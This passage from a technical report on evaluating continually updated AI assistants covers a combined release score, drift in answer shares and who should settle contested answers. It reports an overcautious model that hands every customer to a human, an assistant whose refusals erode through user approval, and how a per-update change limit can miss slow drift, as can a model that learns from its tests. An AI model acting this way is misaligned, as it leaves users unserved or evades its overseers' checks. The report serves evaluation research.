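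A failed experiment shows why the release score combines the pass rate with the fault rate. When Jiang and colleagues used preference training on a few hundred corrected examples, the model began handing every customer to a human immediately. It passed only 15.1% of the cases, yet its fault rate was 1.88%, slightly better than that of the version they released. A developer who looked only at the fault rate would have chosen this model. A weakness of the combined score is that a gain in one part can offset a loss in the other. The last update qualified even though it lowered the pass rate by 1.1 points.

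Replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost of serving an order by 70.5%, not counting spending on research and extra operations staff. Jiang and colleagues have not measured how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones, and they do not report how often the system blames the wrong component.

CARE measures each failure against the company's written procedure at the time, so it can't detect a shift between answers that the procedure allows. If the procedure didn't cover padded claims, a move from 60/30/10 to 36/59/5 wouldn't change the release score.

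### When a test result goes out of date

Every check before release depends on users getting the version the developer tested. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this stops being true once a model learns in use. In its main example, a coding assistant refuses some security requests, and users, many of them legitimate professionals, push back. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it, and the earlier test of its refusals no longer describes its behavior.

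The essay proposes limits on how much a model may change from its tested state, logs of what it learns, and automatic triggers for new tests. It offers no measurements and says none of these remedies is fully developed. It also acknowledges that a developer who releases separate versions can test each one, so its argument applies more to Cursor's five-hour cycle than to updates every two months.

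A limit on change per update can miss slow change, even with separate versions. Suppose B gains 2 points with each update, and the developer runs new tests when any answer moves more than 5 points from the previous version. B can gain 20 points over ten updates without triggering new tests. Measuring from the last fully tested version instead would trigger them at the third update. The essay also warns that a model could learn from being tested, so the developer should keep test conversations out of the transcript pool.

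### A proposed test of answer shares

The test described here would distinguish between averaging, a mixture, amplification of the majority and selection by approval. It is this report's own proposal and has no experimental evidence yet.

The developer writes a set of value conflicts, such as the padded claim, and keeps them out of the training data. Before the update, the deployed model answers each conflict 200 times at a temperature of 1. A judge sorts the answers into A, B, C and "other" without knowing which version wrote them. The developer then counts the answers to similar conflicts in the selected training data, and repeats the 200 samples with the updated model. For a model that starts at 60/30/10, the results might look like this:

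| Selected data | Updated model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 60/30/10 | Mixture |
| 60/30/10 | 78/20/2 | Amplification of the majority |
| 60/30/10 | 36/59/5 | Selection by approval during training |
| 23/58/19 | 23/58/19 | Selection during collection, then faithful imitation |
| 60/30/10 | 30/15/5, and 50% a new compromise | Averaging |

Each measured share has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 200 samples, that is 3.5 percentage points for A, 3.2 for B and 2.1 for C, so if the true share is 60%, the measured share will usually fall between 53% and 67%. The change in A between two such tests has a standard error of 4.9 points, so a change of less than about 10 points could be chance. All the shifts in the table are large enough to detect, but a rise in A from 60% to 65% would not be. Detecting that rise 80% of the time would take about 1,500 samples in each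 test. Tests with 200 samples would also miss a fall in C from 10% to 5% about half the time. If the compromise never appears in 200 samples, its true share could still be as high as 1.5%.

The explanations in the table need further checks. An unchanged split could mean that the model learned the mixture or that it learned nothing. A small trial run on data reweighted to 30/60/10 would show which, because a model that imitates proportions should move towards the new ones. If the most common answer is also the most approved, the developer would need a trial without the approval signal to tell amplification from selection. The developer should also count the answers separately for each type of customer. Otherwise a model that no longer distinguishes law firms from audit departments could pass because its totals are unchanged.

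### Who should decide a contested answer

If the test shows B replacing A, the developer still has to decide whether to allow it. The developer could base the decision on its specification, leave it to users, or follow a rule that keeps several answers in use.

People can criticize a specification if the developer publishes it, and the developer can test every update against it. A specification can also protect people who have no feedback button, such as an honest employee whom a copy wrongly reports. CARE shows that this works when the company running the service writes the procedure. The developer of a general assistant is in a weaker position because it knows little about each customer's workplace, and any mistake in its view of discretion would apply in all of them.

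Users know their own circumstances. The owner of a small firm may not mind a rounded-up taxi fare, since it is the owner's money. Pooled approval is a poor way to consult users because it rewards comforting falsehoods, counts approval from people who padded their expense claims, and lets some customers decide what others get. A setting or a direct instruction avoids these problems because each user chooses for their own copy, and it requires no retraining.

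A developer might keep several answers because nobody has established which one is right. If one answer takes over, the developer can no longer compare results and may find the others hard to recover. But if the copies choose at random, two employees with identical claims get different treatment for no reason. It would be fairer to use each answer in the circumstances that support it. For example, the copies could give answer C where a company has told the assistant to report irregularities. Someone would then have to write those conditions into a specification.

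The specification should probably rule out false reassurance and unauthorised reports, and leave the remaining choice to the customer's instructions. It also needs a default for customers who have given none. For padded claims, B is the better default, because users can switch off alerts they don't want but can't object if they never hear about the claim. That reasoning fails when the mailbox belongs to the person who padded the claim, so in a company account the employer's instructions should take priority over the mailbox owner's.
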